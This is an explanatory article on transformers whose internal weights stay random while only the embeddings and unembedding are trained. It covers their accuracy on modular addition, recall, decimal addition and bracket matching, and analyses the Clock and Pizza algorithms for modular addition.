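# Algorithmic capability in randomly initialised neural networks

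## What is a random transformer with trained embeddings?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in a sequence of symbols and produces a probability for each symbol that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. In a random transformer, as Zhong and Andreas (2024) use the term in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, the internal weights keep their random starting values. Training changes only the two ends of the network: the embeddings, which turn symbols into vectors (lists of numbers), and the unembedding, which turns the last vector into a score for each possible output.

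Researchers build random transformers with trained embeddings to investigate where the procedures inside ordinary, fully trained transformers come from. They keep finding recognisable procedures when they take trained networks apart, work known as mechanistic interpretability. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Networks trained on modular addition, where the total wraps round to zero on reaching a fixed number, have turned out to use one of two algorithms, nicknamed the Clock and the Pizza. Networks that have to recall a pairing from earlier in their input often contain a lookup mechanism called the induction head. A part of a network that carries out an identifiable step like these is called a circuit. Nobody writes circuits into a transformer, and the training data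 contain only inputs and correct answers, so it is unclear how much of a circuit training created and how much was there at the start.

Zhong and Andreas compare two hypotheses. The first is that an untrained transformer does nothing useful, but its architecture makes certain procedures easy to learn, because small changes to the weights that reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, lead efficiently to a working circuit. The second is that, because of the architecture and the usual way of drawing the initial weights, the untrained network already implements the procedures in some form, and training mostly has to make them accessible. Ordinary training can't distinguish between these hypotheses because it changes all the weights at once. Freezing the inside of the network can, because if the first hypothesis were the whole story, a transformer with a permanently random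 interior should fail at these tasks, however well its input and output layers are trained.

### One input through a two-layer transformer

A recall task that Zhong and Andreas call needle-in-a-haystack illustrates how such a transformer works. The input lists markers, each followed by a value, and ends by repeating one of the markers. The correct answer is the value that followed that marker the first time. For the input a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, the answer is 2.

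The network receives this input as nine numbers: 128, 1, 129, 2, 130, 3, 131, 4, 159. Each number identifies a token, the basic unit of input. The b in the list is token 129 while the b at the end is token 159, because the task uses a separate set of tokens for the final query. The network can't infer from the numbering that both tokens stand for b, so it has to learn this in training.

**Embedding.** A token embedding matrix holds one vector per token and a positional embedding matrix holds one vector per position. The network adds the two, so the token $x_i$ at position $i$ enters the first layer as

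$$h^{(0)}_i = E_{\text{token}}[x_i] + E_{\text{pos}}[i].$$

Each vector has as many coordinates as the network's width, which is 1,024 in the main experiments. Without the positional part, the network could not easily distinguish a value that follows b from one that follows c.

**Attention.** The vectors then pass through the intermediate layers, each of which has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the resulting scores into weights:

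$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V h_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and softmax exponentiates a set of scores and rescales them to add up to one. Where $a_{ij}$ is large, position $i$ "attends to" position $j$. The head then adds its output to the vector already at position $i$. Every later layer does the same, so the running total at each position carries information between layers. Elhage and colleagues call this total the residual stream. They also point out that a head has two separable functions. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from (the QK circuit), and the value and output matrices determine what gets copied and in what form (the OV circuit).

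In the example, the first-layer head at position 4, which holds the value 2, attends to position 3, which holds the marker b, so the vector at position 4 then contains both the 2 and a trace of the b before it. In the second layer, the query from the final b matches that trace, and the head copies the 2 to the last position. This second head is the induction head: it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what followed it. The mechanism needs two layers because position 4 contains nothing about b for a query to match until the first layer has run. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a small trained network with two attention layers showed activity in only four subspaces, or groups of directions, of the residual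 stream.

**Feed-forward layer.** After attention, a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. It typically expands the vector to four times its width, applies a curved function to each coordinate, and projects the result back down. The recall procedure doesn't need this layer, which is why it appears in attention-only networks. The trained network for arithmetic in *Assign and Add* (2026) has a feed-forward layer only after the second round of attention.

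**Unembedding.** The matrix $U$ holds one row per token. Multiplying the final vector at the last position by $U$ gives every token a score, and a last softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(U h^{(m)}_n\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of layers and $n$ the length of the input. If all has gone well, token 2 gets nearly all of the probability.

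Elhage and colleagues analyse a "zero-layer" transformer, in which each token goes straight from embedding to unembedding. Such a network can predict the next token only from the current one. In the recall example, its prediction would depend only on the final b. So however much the trained embedding and unembedding contribute, attention has to bring the 2 from earlier in the list to the last position.

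### What training changes and what stays fixed

$E$ denotes the two embedding matrices, $F$ all the intermediate layers and $U$ the unembedding. Full training and embedding-only training minimise the same quantity, the negative log-probability that the network gives to the correct next token, summed over the training data. They differ in which parameters the optimiser may change.

| | Full training | Embedding-only training |
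|---|---|---|
| Objective | $\arg\min_{E,F,U} \sum -\log p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1\cdots n}; E,F,U)$ | $\arg\min_{E,U} \sum -\log p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1\cdots n}; E,F,U)$ |
| Token and positional embeddings $E$ | trained | trained |
| Intermediate layers $F$ | trained | **frozen at random initial values** |
| Unembedding $U$ | trained | trained |

$F$ still appears inside the probability on the right-hand side. Each training step computes how the error depends on the input embeddings, and that dependence runs through the frozen layers. The embeddings therefore adapt to one draw of random weights, and there is no reason to expect them to work with another.

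Embedding-only training differs from two older ways of using random networks. Reservoir computing trains only the readout of a random network, which would correspond to training $U$ alone. Work on "lottery tickets" searches a random network for a good subnetwork and deletes the remaining connections. Embedding-only training keeps every connection and adjusts both what goes into the random network and how its output is read.

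Zhong and Andreas initialised their random transformers in an ordinary way, using Hugging Face's version of the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. The entries of most weight matrices, including the query, key and value matrices and the untrained embeddings, start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. For the feed-forward layers, the standard deviation is $0.02/\sqrt{2m}$ in a network with $m$ layers, or 0.01 when there are two. Biases start at zero. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors entering each attention and feed-forward part to a standard size, starts with no further adjustment.

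The scaling with depth comes from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, in which Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2. They used it to offset the build-up as each layer adds its output to the residual stream. They describe applying the factor to "residual layers", while Zhong and Andreas mention only feed-forward layers. In a two-layer network, this difference changes the spread of the weights in some matrices by a factor of two.

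Before any training, a head with random weights and random inputs spreads its attention almost evenly, as a rough calculation shows. After normalisation, a vector of width 1,024 has a length of about 32, so each coordinate of a query or key has a typical size of about 0.02 × 32 = 0.64. For two unrelated vectors, the attention score after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ then has a typical size of about 0.4. Since $e^{0.4}$ is about 1.5, a position that scores this much above average gets only about 1.5 times the average weight. The recall procedure needs attention concentrated on one position in a list of up to 30 pairs, and because the weights are frozen, that concentration has to come from the choice of embeddings.

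By default, Hugging Face's GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Zhong and Andreas switched this off, so a token's input and output vectors can be unrelated.

Far more parameters are frozen than trained. A layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, with $4d^2$ in the four attention matrices and $8d^2$ in the two feed-forward matrices. Two layers of width 1,024 have 25,194,496 frozen parameters, including biases and normalisation. In the bracket-matching task, the network has to tell whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced, using a vocabulary of four tokens. Training adjusts 4,096 parameters in the token embedding, 81,920 in the positional embedding and 4,096 in the unembedding. The total is 90,112, or about one in 280 of the network's parameters. More than nine tenths of these trained parameters describe positions rather than the brackets themselves.

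Tasks with larger vocabularies have more trainable parameters. Needle-in-a-haystack has 626,688, which is still under 3% of the network. Widening a random transformer mostly adds frozen random parameters, which lowers the trainable share. The number of frozen parameters grows with the square of the width, while the number of trainable ones grows only in proportion to it. A bracket-matching network of width 16 would have 1,408 trainable parameters and about 6,600 frozen ones.

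### The inference from success

At width 1,024, random transformers reached perfect median test accuracy on the recall and bracket tasks and on two kinds of addition. Zhong and Andreas infer from results like these that the learnable functions are those "already implemented (up to a choice of encoding scheme)" by the random network. If embedding-only training succeeds, they reason, the random network already computes the target function on some subspace of its possible inputs, and training only had to find an encoding that exposes it.

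Suppose someone finds a machine with unlabelled keys and lamps, and discovers that they can use it to add by sticking the right numerals on the keys and lamps, without opening the case. It would be natural to say that the machine could already add and only lacked labels. The embeddings are like the labels on the keys, and the unembedding is like the labels on the lamps.

The set-up keeps the embeddings fairly simple. A token has the same vector wherever it occurs, and a position has the same vector whatever token sits there, so an embedding cannot by itself depend on how tokens combine. The network also cannot store all the answers for bracket matching in its 90,112 trained parameters, because there are more than $10^{18}$ strings of exactly 60 brackets. This argument is weaker for modular addition, which has only 39,601 possible questions when the modulus is 199, fewer than the network has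 trainable parameters. For that task, the evidence against memorisation has to come from the 5% of questions that Zhong and Andreas kept out of training.

The inference also answers only part of the puzzle that prompted it. If a random network does contain a usable procedure for recall, full training might refine that procedure, or it might build another and leave the first unused. Zhong and Andreas explicitly leave this question open.

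The machine analogy fits the labels poorly. A numeral on a key carries almost no information, while the label for a single token here is a list of 1,024 numbers that training has fitted to the correct answers. *Fixed Universal Transformer*, a later theoretical paper, proves that randomly initialised transformers can almost surely simulate any transformer of a given class through a suitable input embedding. In its construction, the embedding encodes a description of the network to be simulated. This result makes it important to ask how much such labels can contribute to a model's performance.

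## Which algorithmic tasks can it perform?

Random transformers of width 1,024 perfectly solved modular addition, recall, ten-digit addition and bracket matching. Zhong and Andreas chose these four tasks because researchers often use them as small-scale models of what large language models do. Some of the tasks require more from the frozen layers than others, and a perfect score on a more demanding task is stronger evidence that a random network contains a useful procedure.

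### The four tasks

**Modular addition.** The input is two numbers from 0 to 198, and the answer is their sum modulo 199. For 150 and 100, the answer is 51, because 250 is 51 more than 199. Zhong and Andreas trained every network on the same randomly chosen 95% of the possible questions and tested it on the other 5%, about 1,980 questions.

This split makes the test somewhat easier than it looks. Because 150 + 100 and 100 + 150 count as different questions, about 95% of the test questions also appear in the training data with the numbers in the opposite order. A network that memorised the training answers and ignored the order of the numbers could score about 95% without having learned to add. To reach 100%, it would also have to answer the roughly 100 test questions that are new in both orders.

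**Needle-in-a-haystack** is the recall task from the earlier worked example, where the input a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b has the answer 2. Each list has 1 to 30 pairs, with every length equally likely, and the values are whole numbers from 1 to 127. Guessing at random among all 127 values would succeed less than 1% of the time. Picking at random from the values in the list would succeed about 13% of the time, mainly because some lists are very short.

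**Decimal addition.** The network adds two ten-digit numbers, with the digits of both numbers and the answer in reverse order. In a two-digit version, 39 + 71 = 110 becomes the input 9 3 1 7 and the output 0 1 1.

Reversing the digits lets the network start with the units, as people do on paper, so it computes each carry before the digit that depends on it. Sums in the normal order are harder for transformers. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of small two-layer transformers on both orders. The networks got 76.4% of the output right on reversed ten-digit sums, but only 59.1% on five-digit sums in the normal order.

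The network also never has to follow a long chain of carries, because its input includes the answer digits before the one it is predicting. The previous column always shows whether there is a carry. For example, if the two digits there add up to nine, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came in and another went out, while a 9 means that no carry came in or went out.

**Bracket matching.** The task is to decide whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from the left, there are never more closing brackets than opening ones. For example, (())() is balanced. The string )( has equal numbers of each but is unbalanced because it starts with a closing bracket.

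Strings of random brackets are almost always unbalanced, and usually obviously so. Zhong and Andreas therefore started from a balanced string two thirds of the time and from a random one otherwise. They then swapped some brackets with probability one half and, independently, flipped some with probability one half. By a rough estimate, about 70% of the resulting strings are unbalanced, so a network would score about 70% by always answering "unbalanced".

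For the last three tasks, Zhong and Andreas generated 10,000 batches of 1,000 new examples during training and tested every network on the same held-out set. Modular addition has a limited number of possible questions, so they went through its training set 5,000 times.

### Accuracy at two widths

Zhong and Andreas compared random transformers with fully trained transformers and a fully trained LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads its input one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Every network had two layers.

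| Task | Random, width 16 | Random, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 1.3% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 7.5% | 100.0% | 12.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 26.6% | 100.0% | 67.5% | 100.0% | 53.0% |
| Bracket matching | 87.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

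Each figure is the median test accuracy of ten runs, each from a new random start. The median could be 100% even if as many as four runs did poorly, but Zhong and Andreas report that the wide random transformers succeeded consistently.

At width 16, random transformers mostly did little better than guessing. They scored 1.3% on modular addition, where a blind guess would score 0.5%, and 7.5% on recall, which is lower than they would have got by picking any value in the list. They scored 26.6% on decimal addition, but a network that got the format of the answers right but guessed every digit would score about 19% if Zhong and Andreas graded each output token separately, as Shinnick and colleagues did when they reused the task. The transformers clearly beat the simplest strategy only on brackets.

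The fully trained transformers of width 16 also failed at recall, with 12.0% accuracy. Shinnick and colleagues got a similar result, 11.3%, when they trained a two-layer network of this width from a random start. When they first trained the same kind of network to predict sequences of nested brackets and then trained it on recall, its average accuracy rose to 98.3%. Width 16 is therefore enough for recall, but ordinary training fails to find a solution. This doesn't explain why the random transformer failed at the same width, because its internal weights are fixed.

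In the table, the fully trained transformer of width 1,024 scores 92.3% on brackets, lower than the random transformer of the same width, even though full training can adjust everything that embedding-only training can, and more. Zhong and Andreas attribute this to imperfect training settings, and a later experiment supports them. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) generated bracket strings in the same way and used the same width, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. One of their fully trained networks reached only 93.0%, while a simpler one, without residual connections or layer normalisation, reached 100%. The 92.3% score is therefore poor evidence that freezing the internal weights is an advantage.

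Networks that scored 92% or 93% may have only compared the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. By a rough estimate, this shortcut would give the right answer a little over 90% of the time, because few strings in the data have equal totals but the wrong order. Neither group reports checking whether its networks did this.

### Which embeddings need training

To find out which trained matrices matter, Zhong and Andreas repeated the experiment at width 1,024 with some of them also frozen at their random starting values.

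| Trained parts | Modular addition, training questions | Modular addition, test questions | Needle-in-a-haystack | Decimal addition | Bracket matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 47.9% | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Token and positional embeddings only | 68.3% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Token embeddings and unembedding, positions frozen | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100.0% |

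Training only the unembedding, as in reservoir computing, didn't solve any of the tasks. Its best result was 92.3% on brackets, which it could have reached by comparing the totals of each kind of bracket. Untrained heads attend almost evenly, so the last position receives roughly the average of all the vectors in the string. A trained unembedding can tell from this average which kind of bracket is more common, but the average contains little information about the order of the brackets.

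On modular addition, the same networks learned nearly half of the training answers but did no better than chance on the test. Most of the test questions were training questions with the numbers swapped, so these networks didn't treat the two orders as the same question. This overlap is therefore less likely to explain the perfect score of random transformers with all their embeddings trained.

Training only the input embeddings was enough for three of the four tasks (recall, decimal addition and brackets), because the embeddings can adapt to a random, untrained unembedding. Zhong and Andreas conclude that all three matrices need training for a random transformer to do all the tasks reliably, which is true of the four tasks as a set but not of these three.

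Modular addition is the exception, possibly because each input number can lead to many different answers. In the recall task, the value 2 always has the answer 2, so training can adjust its embedding until the frozen unembedding gives that answer the highest score. In modular addition, the number 150 appears in sums with 199 different answers, so adjusting its embedding to favour one of them would not solve the task.

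Training the positional embeddings matters most for decimal addition, where accuracy fell to 48.5% when they stayed random. The network has to line up digits from the same column, and the digits' values don't indicate which column they are in. Freezing the positional embeddings made no difference in bracket matching. They contain most of the parameters normally trained for that task, so the network can do it with only 8,192 trained parameters, about one in 3,000 of its total.

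### What the tasks require of attention

Zhong and Andreas also measured how hard the tasks are for a transformer that can't choose where to attend. In this baseline, every position receives a prefix sum, which is the plain sum of the vectors at all positions up to and including its own. With two layers and a width of 512, the network scored 17.7% on recall, 26.4% on decimal addition and 97.3% on brackets.

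They take these scores as confirmation that the tasks are difficult, but the bracket score suggests that this task is easy, since the network without selective attention did better than the fully trained transformer of width 1,024. The task needs little more than running totals. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing bracket as −1, the prefix sums for (())() are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. For ())( they are 1, 0, −1, 0, and the −1 reveals the mistake. The first layer can compute these totals, its feed-forward part can flag any that are negative, and the second layer can add up the flags. A random transformer could therefore solve the bracket task without its attention picking out a particular token.

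Modular addition may not require selective attention either. Zhong and Andreas report no prefix-sum score for it, but the input has only two numbers, and a plain sum brings information about both to the last position. The feed-forward layers can then turn that sum into the right answer.

Recall and decimal addition are much stronger tests. The baseline's 17.7% on recall is only a little better than picking a value from the list at random, because it is hard to tell from a sum of the whole list which value belongs to which marker. On decimal addition, the baseline did about as well as a random transformer of width 16. A random transformer of width 1,024 gets both tasks right every time, so its attention must be selecting positions usefully, even though its query and key matrices are random.

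The Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts formal languages by the kind of machine that can recognise them, ranks the tasks differently. Zhong and Andreas place recall in its simplest class, brackets in the next and decimal addition in a higher one. But the hierarchy concerns inputs of unlimited length, and checking brackets in such inputs requires memory that can grow. The strings here have at most 60 brackets and the network can access all of them at once, so the prefix-sum baseline is a better guide to what the tasks require of a transformer.

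### Several lookups in a row

Liu and colleagues tested random transformers on a harder recall task they call *k*-hop induction heads, in which the network makes *k* lookups, each starting from the result of the one before. One hop means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and taking the letter that follows it, as an induction head does. Each further hop repeats this from the letter just found.

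In the string aabccabca, the last a before the final one is in sixth place and is followed by b, so the one-hop answer for the final a is b. The previous b is in third place and is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c. There is no earlier c, so the three-hop answer is a special token that means "does not exist".

Liu and colleagues used sequences of up to 100 tokens with four letters, and the network had to answer at every position. The five possible answers were the four letters and a "does not exist" token, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The networks had two attention heads per layer. They used two layers for one hop, three for two hops, and four for three or four hops.

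The researchers started with attention-only networks because their theorems about random transformers apply to such networks. They then added layer normalisation and residual connections, which add each layer's output to the vector already at that position. The scores for random transformers are averages over five runs in which only the embedding and unembedding were trained.

| Task | Random, attention only | Fully trained, attention only | Random, with residual connections and normalisation | Fully trained, with residual connections and normalisation |
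|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket matching | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| 1 hop | 29.4% | 8.4% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| 2 hops | 30.5% | 51.8% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 3 hops | 32.6% | 99.5% | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| 4 hops | 35.2% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 100.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the random transformers' attention-only scores nontrivial because they are above 20%. This is doubtful, at least for one hop. No letter follows itself in their training strings, so the one-hop answer is never the current letter. A network that learned only this rule and guessed among the other three letters would be right about a third of the time, slightly more often than the random transformer was.

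On two hops, adding residual connections raised the random transformer's accuracy from 30.5% to 54.3%, and adding normalisation raised it further to 85.7%. Residual connections plausibly help with lookups because the first step of recall is to give a position information about the previous token while keeping information about its own. Without a residual connection, attention replaces the vector at each position, so a head has to fetch both pieces of information at once.

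The fully trained attention-only network scored 8.4% on one hop, which is hard to explain. Random guessing would score 20%, and similar networks with more layers scored over 95% on three and four hops, which should be harder. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this result. They also report 5.5% on one hop for random transformers with residual connections but no normalisation. A network that always answered with the same letter would beat both scores, so they are probably due to failed training and are weak evidence of what such networks can represent.

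Liu and colleagues also built a fixed network by hand, with internal weights that are all 0 or 1, and trained only its embedding and unembedding. With residual connections and normalisation, this network scored 100% at every number of hops, while random transformers of the same width and depth got 4% to 14% of answers wrong. Training only the embeddings can therefore be enough for repeated lookups, but random internal weights make good embeddings harder to find.

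The random transformer's accuracy fell from one hop to two, rose at three and fell again at four. These scores don't show how much harder each extra hop is, because Liu and colleagues also changed the network's width and the number of training steps. The width was 456 for one hop, 1,024 for two and 2,280 for three and four, and the tasks with more hops had up to six times as many training steps. In a separate two-hop test, they found that accuracy depends on width and that embedding-only training works well once the network is wide enough.

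They also added frozen random feed-forward layers to the networks with residual connections and normalisation, which makes them more like the transformers that Zhong and Andreas used. On two hops, the hand-built network stayed at 100% but the random transformer fell from 85.7% to 66.2%, so their description of the good performance as robust to this change is true only of the hand-built network. The random transformer also fell on four hops, from 89.2% to 70.9%, but improved on three hops, from 92.6% to 98.7%.

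## How can trained embeddings make a random network compute?

A frozen random layer scrambles its input vectors the same way every time, so training can fit the embeddings to the scrambling. In the recall task, for example, a head's frozen value and output matrices turn the vector for the value 2 into a very different vector. As long as different values produce different vectors, the unembedding can learn which one corresponds to 2.

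This explains how a random network can pass information along, but the tasks also require it to combine its inputs. Zhong and Andreas looked for signs of how random transformers do this on two of the four tasks. They found embeddings arranged in a circle on modular addition, and the attention pattern of an induction head on recall. They also chose weights by hand with which a small transformer could solve each of the four tasks. This shows that a solution exists, but not that random transformers use it.

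### Numbers on a circle

Addition modulo 5 shows why a circle is useful. If the numbers 0 to 4 are evenly spaced around a circle, they are 72° apart, with 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. Adding these two angles gives 504°, and subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 144°. This is the position of 2, which is the value of 3 + 4 modulo 5. Adding a number means rotating by its angle, and sums wrap around because a full turn returns to the same point.

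As a vector, the number $a$ becomes

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing. With $k = 1$, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. With $k = 2$ and a modulus of 5, they are 144° apart, but each number still has a place of its own.

Zhong and Andreas found such a circle in a random transformer trained on modular addition. When they plotted the trained token embeddings along the first and third principal components, two of the directions in which the embeddings vary most, the numbers formed a ring.

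Networks can learn modular addition without forming circles. In an earlier paper, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu, Andreas and colleagues trained all the weights of many small transformers on addition modulo 59. By their strict test, about 34% of the successful one-layer networks and 10% of the two-layer ones had circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. The circle in the random transformer is therefore a clue to its method, although Zhong and Andreas show it in a plot and don't report a score on that test.

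### The Clock

Zhong and colleagues describe two procedures that start from circular embeddings. The first is the Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in fully trained transformers. It adds the two angles, as in the example above. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, so it has to use the trigonometric identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
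$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

With a modulus of 5, the vector for 3 is (−0.81, −0.59) and the vector for 4 is (0.31, −0.95). The identities combine them into (−0.81, 0.59), the vector for 2.

To read off the answer, the network compares this vector with the vector of every possible answer $c$. The comparison gives each answer the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

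In the example, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

The Clock needs to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Adding vectors or passing them through a matrix can't do this. Attention can help, because it multiplies the vectors it moves by weights that depend on the input.

### The Pizza

The second procedure, the Pizza, averages the two vectors. The midpoint between 3 and 4 lies in the direction 252°, halfway between 216° and 288°, and about 0.81 of the way from the centre of the circle to its edge. The pairs 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 also have the answer 2. Their midpoints lie in the direction 72°, opposite 252°, so all three midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

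The network now has to treat opposite directions as the same, and absolute values can do this. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version. If the midpoint has coordinates $(x, y)$, the network computes

$$\alpha = |x| - |y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The vector $(\alpha, \beta)$ has roughly twice the angle of the midpoint. For 3 + 4, the midpoint is (−0.25, −0.77) and $(\alpha, \beta)$ is (−0.52, 0.35), at about 146°. The nearest number on the circle is 2, at 144°.

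A feed-forward layer can easily compute absolute values. Many such layers use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The Pizza algorithm therefore needs almost nothing from attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) writes out a Pizza network in which each attention head gives both numbers a fixed weight of one half, and only the ReLU layer does more than add and rescale.

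The Pizza has a weakness, which shows in its score for each answer:

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle and is zero when they are directly opposite. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, the centre, but different answers. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. On a circle of 199 numbers, the midpoints of the most nearly opposite pairs are less than 1% of the way from the centre to the edge.

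Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

A Clock benefits from extra circles too. On a single circle of 199 numbers, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score about 0.9995, so a small error could change the answer. A second circle with a different spacing separates these neighbours. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of randomly chosen circles needed for a comfortable gap between the correct answer's score and the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They regard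 the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one algorithm, in which each circle narrows down the candidates a little until only one is left.

### What a random layer does to a circle

Both procedures seem to need carefully chosen weights, but a circle reduces how much the weights matter. Suppose the embedding places $a$ at $\cos(wa)\,u + \sin(wa)\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are two perpendicular directions among the 1,024 dimensions. A neuron in a frozen feed-forward layer multiplies what it receives by a random vector $r$. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, its input from $a$ is

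$$(r\cdot u)\cos wa + (r\cdot v)\sin wa = R\cos(wa - \varphi).$$

This is a wave that rises and falls as $a$ moves round the circle. The random weights affect only its size $R$ and its phase $\varphi$, the point on the circle where it peaks. A feed-forward layer in a network of width 1,024 typically has 4,096 neurons, so it produces 4,096 waves with peaks scattered round the circle. Even untrained, the layer has the kind of neurons that researchers find in trained networks.

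*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that neurons with random phases can be enough for modular addition. Each neuron in its network adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, with independent random phases, and applies a ReLU to the sum. Because the ReLU bends at zero, the neuron's output contains a component that depends on $a + b$. The output weights are also waves, with phases that match the neurons' phases, so these components add up across neurons while the others tend to cancel. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

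A random transformer doesn't quite meet the conditions of this proof, because the matrix that collects the neurons' outputs is random too. The trained unembedding can only weight the 1,024 coordinates that this frozen matrix produces by mixing the outputs of 4,096 neurons, so it can't give each neuron its own weight. The proof makes it plausible that a wide random layer can add, but it doesn't establish that random transformers add in this way.

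Fully trained networks can be similarly untidy. Zhong and colleagues analysed a simplified Pizza network without attention and found that one of its circles used 44 neurons pointing in many directions. Together, these neurons approximated the angle doubling that the simple formula does with four absolute values.

### Clock or Pizza in the random transformer?

A Pizza only requires even attention, and an untrained head already spreads its attention almost evenly, so the Pizza might seem the more natural procedure for a random transformer. Zhong and Andreas's hand construction for modular addition also uses Pizzas. It runs three in parallel to handle opposite numbers, and each uses two coordinates of the hidden vector.

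However, they concluded from two measures introduced in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a random transformer's solution was "Clock-like".

**Gradient symmetricity** measures whether the two inputs affect the scores in the same way. It is calculated by taking the gradient of one possible answer's score with respect to each input's embedding, comparing the directions of the two gradients, and averaging the comparison over many questions. A value of 1 means the two gradients always point the same way. A Pizza should score 1, because its scores depend only on the sum of the two embeddings.

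**Distance irrelevance** measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs. It is 0 if the distance fully determines the score, and 1 if the score varies as much among pairs the same distance apart as it does overall. A network using the Pizza algorithm should have a low value, because its scores shrink as the inputs move apart.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
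|---|---|---|
| Typical Pizza (Zhong and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Typical Clock (Zhong and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Random transformer (Zhong and Andreas) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Of the two numbers, only distance irrelevance supports the Clock-like reading. The random transformer's value is close to the Clock's and well above the 0 to 0.4 range that Zhong and colleagues consider typical of Pizzas. But its gradient symmetricity is much closer to the Pizza's. Under the Clock's formula, the two responses differ in direction by the angle between the two inputs, so a perfect Clock's gradient symmetricity would average 0 over all pairs.

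Zhong and colleagues also explain how to classify a network when the measures conflict. They treat distance irrelevance as decisive for identifying a Pizza, and they use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. By these rules, the random transformer isn't a Pizza and probably isn't a Clock, although its gradient symmetricity of 0.88 is below the 0.98 they used as a dividing line. Most of their networks with circular embeddings had either low gradient symmetricity or low distance irrelevance, but the random transformer has neither.

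The random transformer could be using a mixture of the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network can treat some of its circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They also use a more direct test, keeping a single circle and seeing which formula predicts the network's scores. In their Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. Zhong and Andreas give only the two summary measures for the random transformer, so a mixture remains possible.

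The reference values also call for caution because they come from one-layer networks of width 128, trained on addition modulo 59, while the random transformer has two layers and a width of 1,024. Zhong and colleagues found that wider networks tend to learn the Pizza algorithm. At width 1,024 with ordinary attention, they obtained a clear example after several tries, with a symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. The random transformer's values are very different, so width alone doesn't explain them.

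Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the distinction between the Clock and Pizza algorithms in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the feed-forward neurons of the original Clock and Pizza networks one circle at a time. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that averaging two points on a circle produces. They argue that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock, as originally described, doesn't arise naturally in practice.

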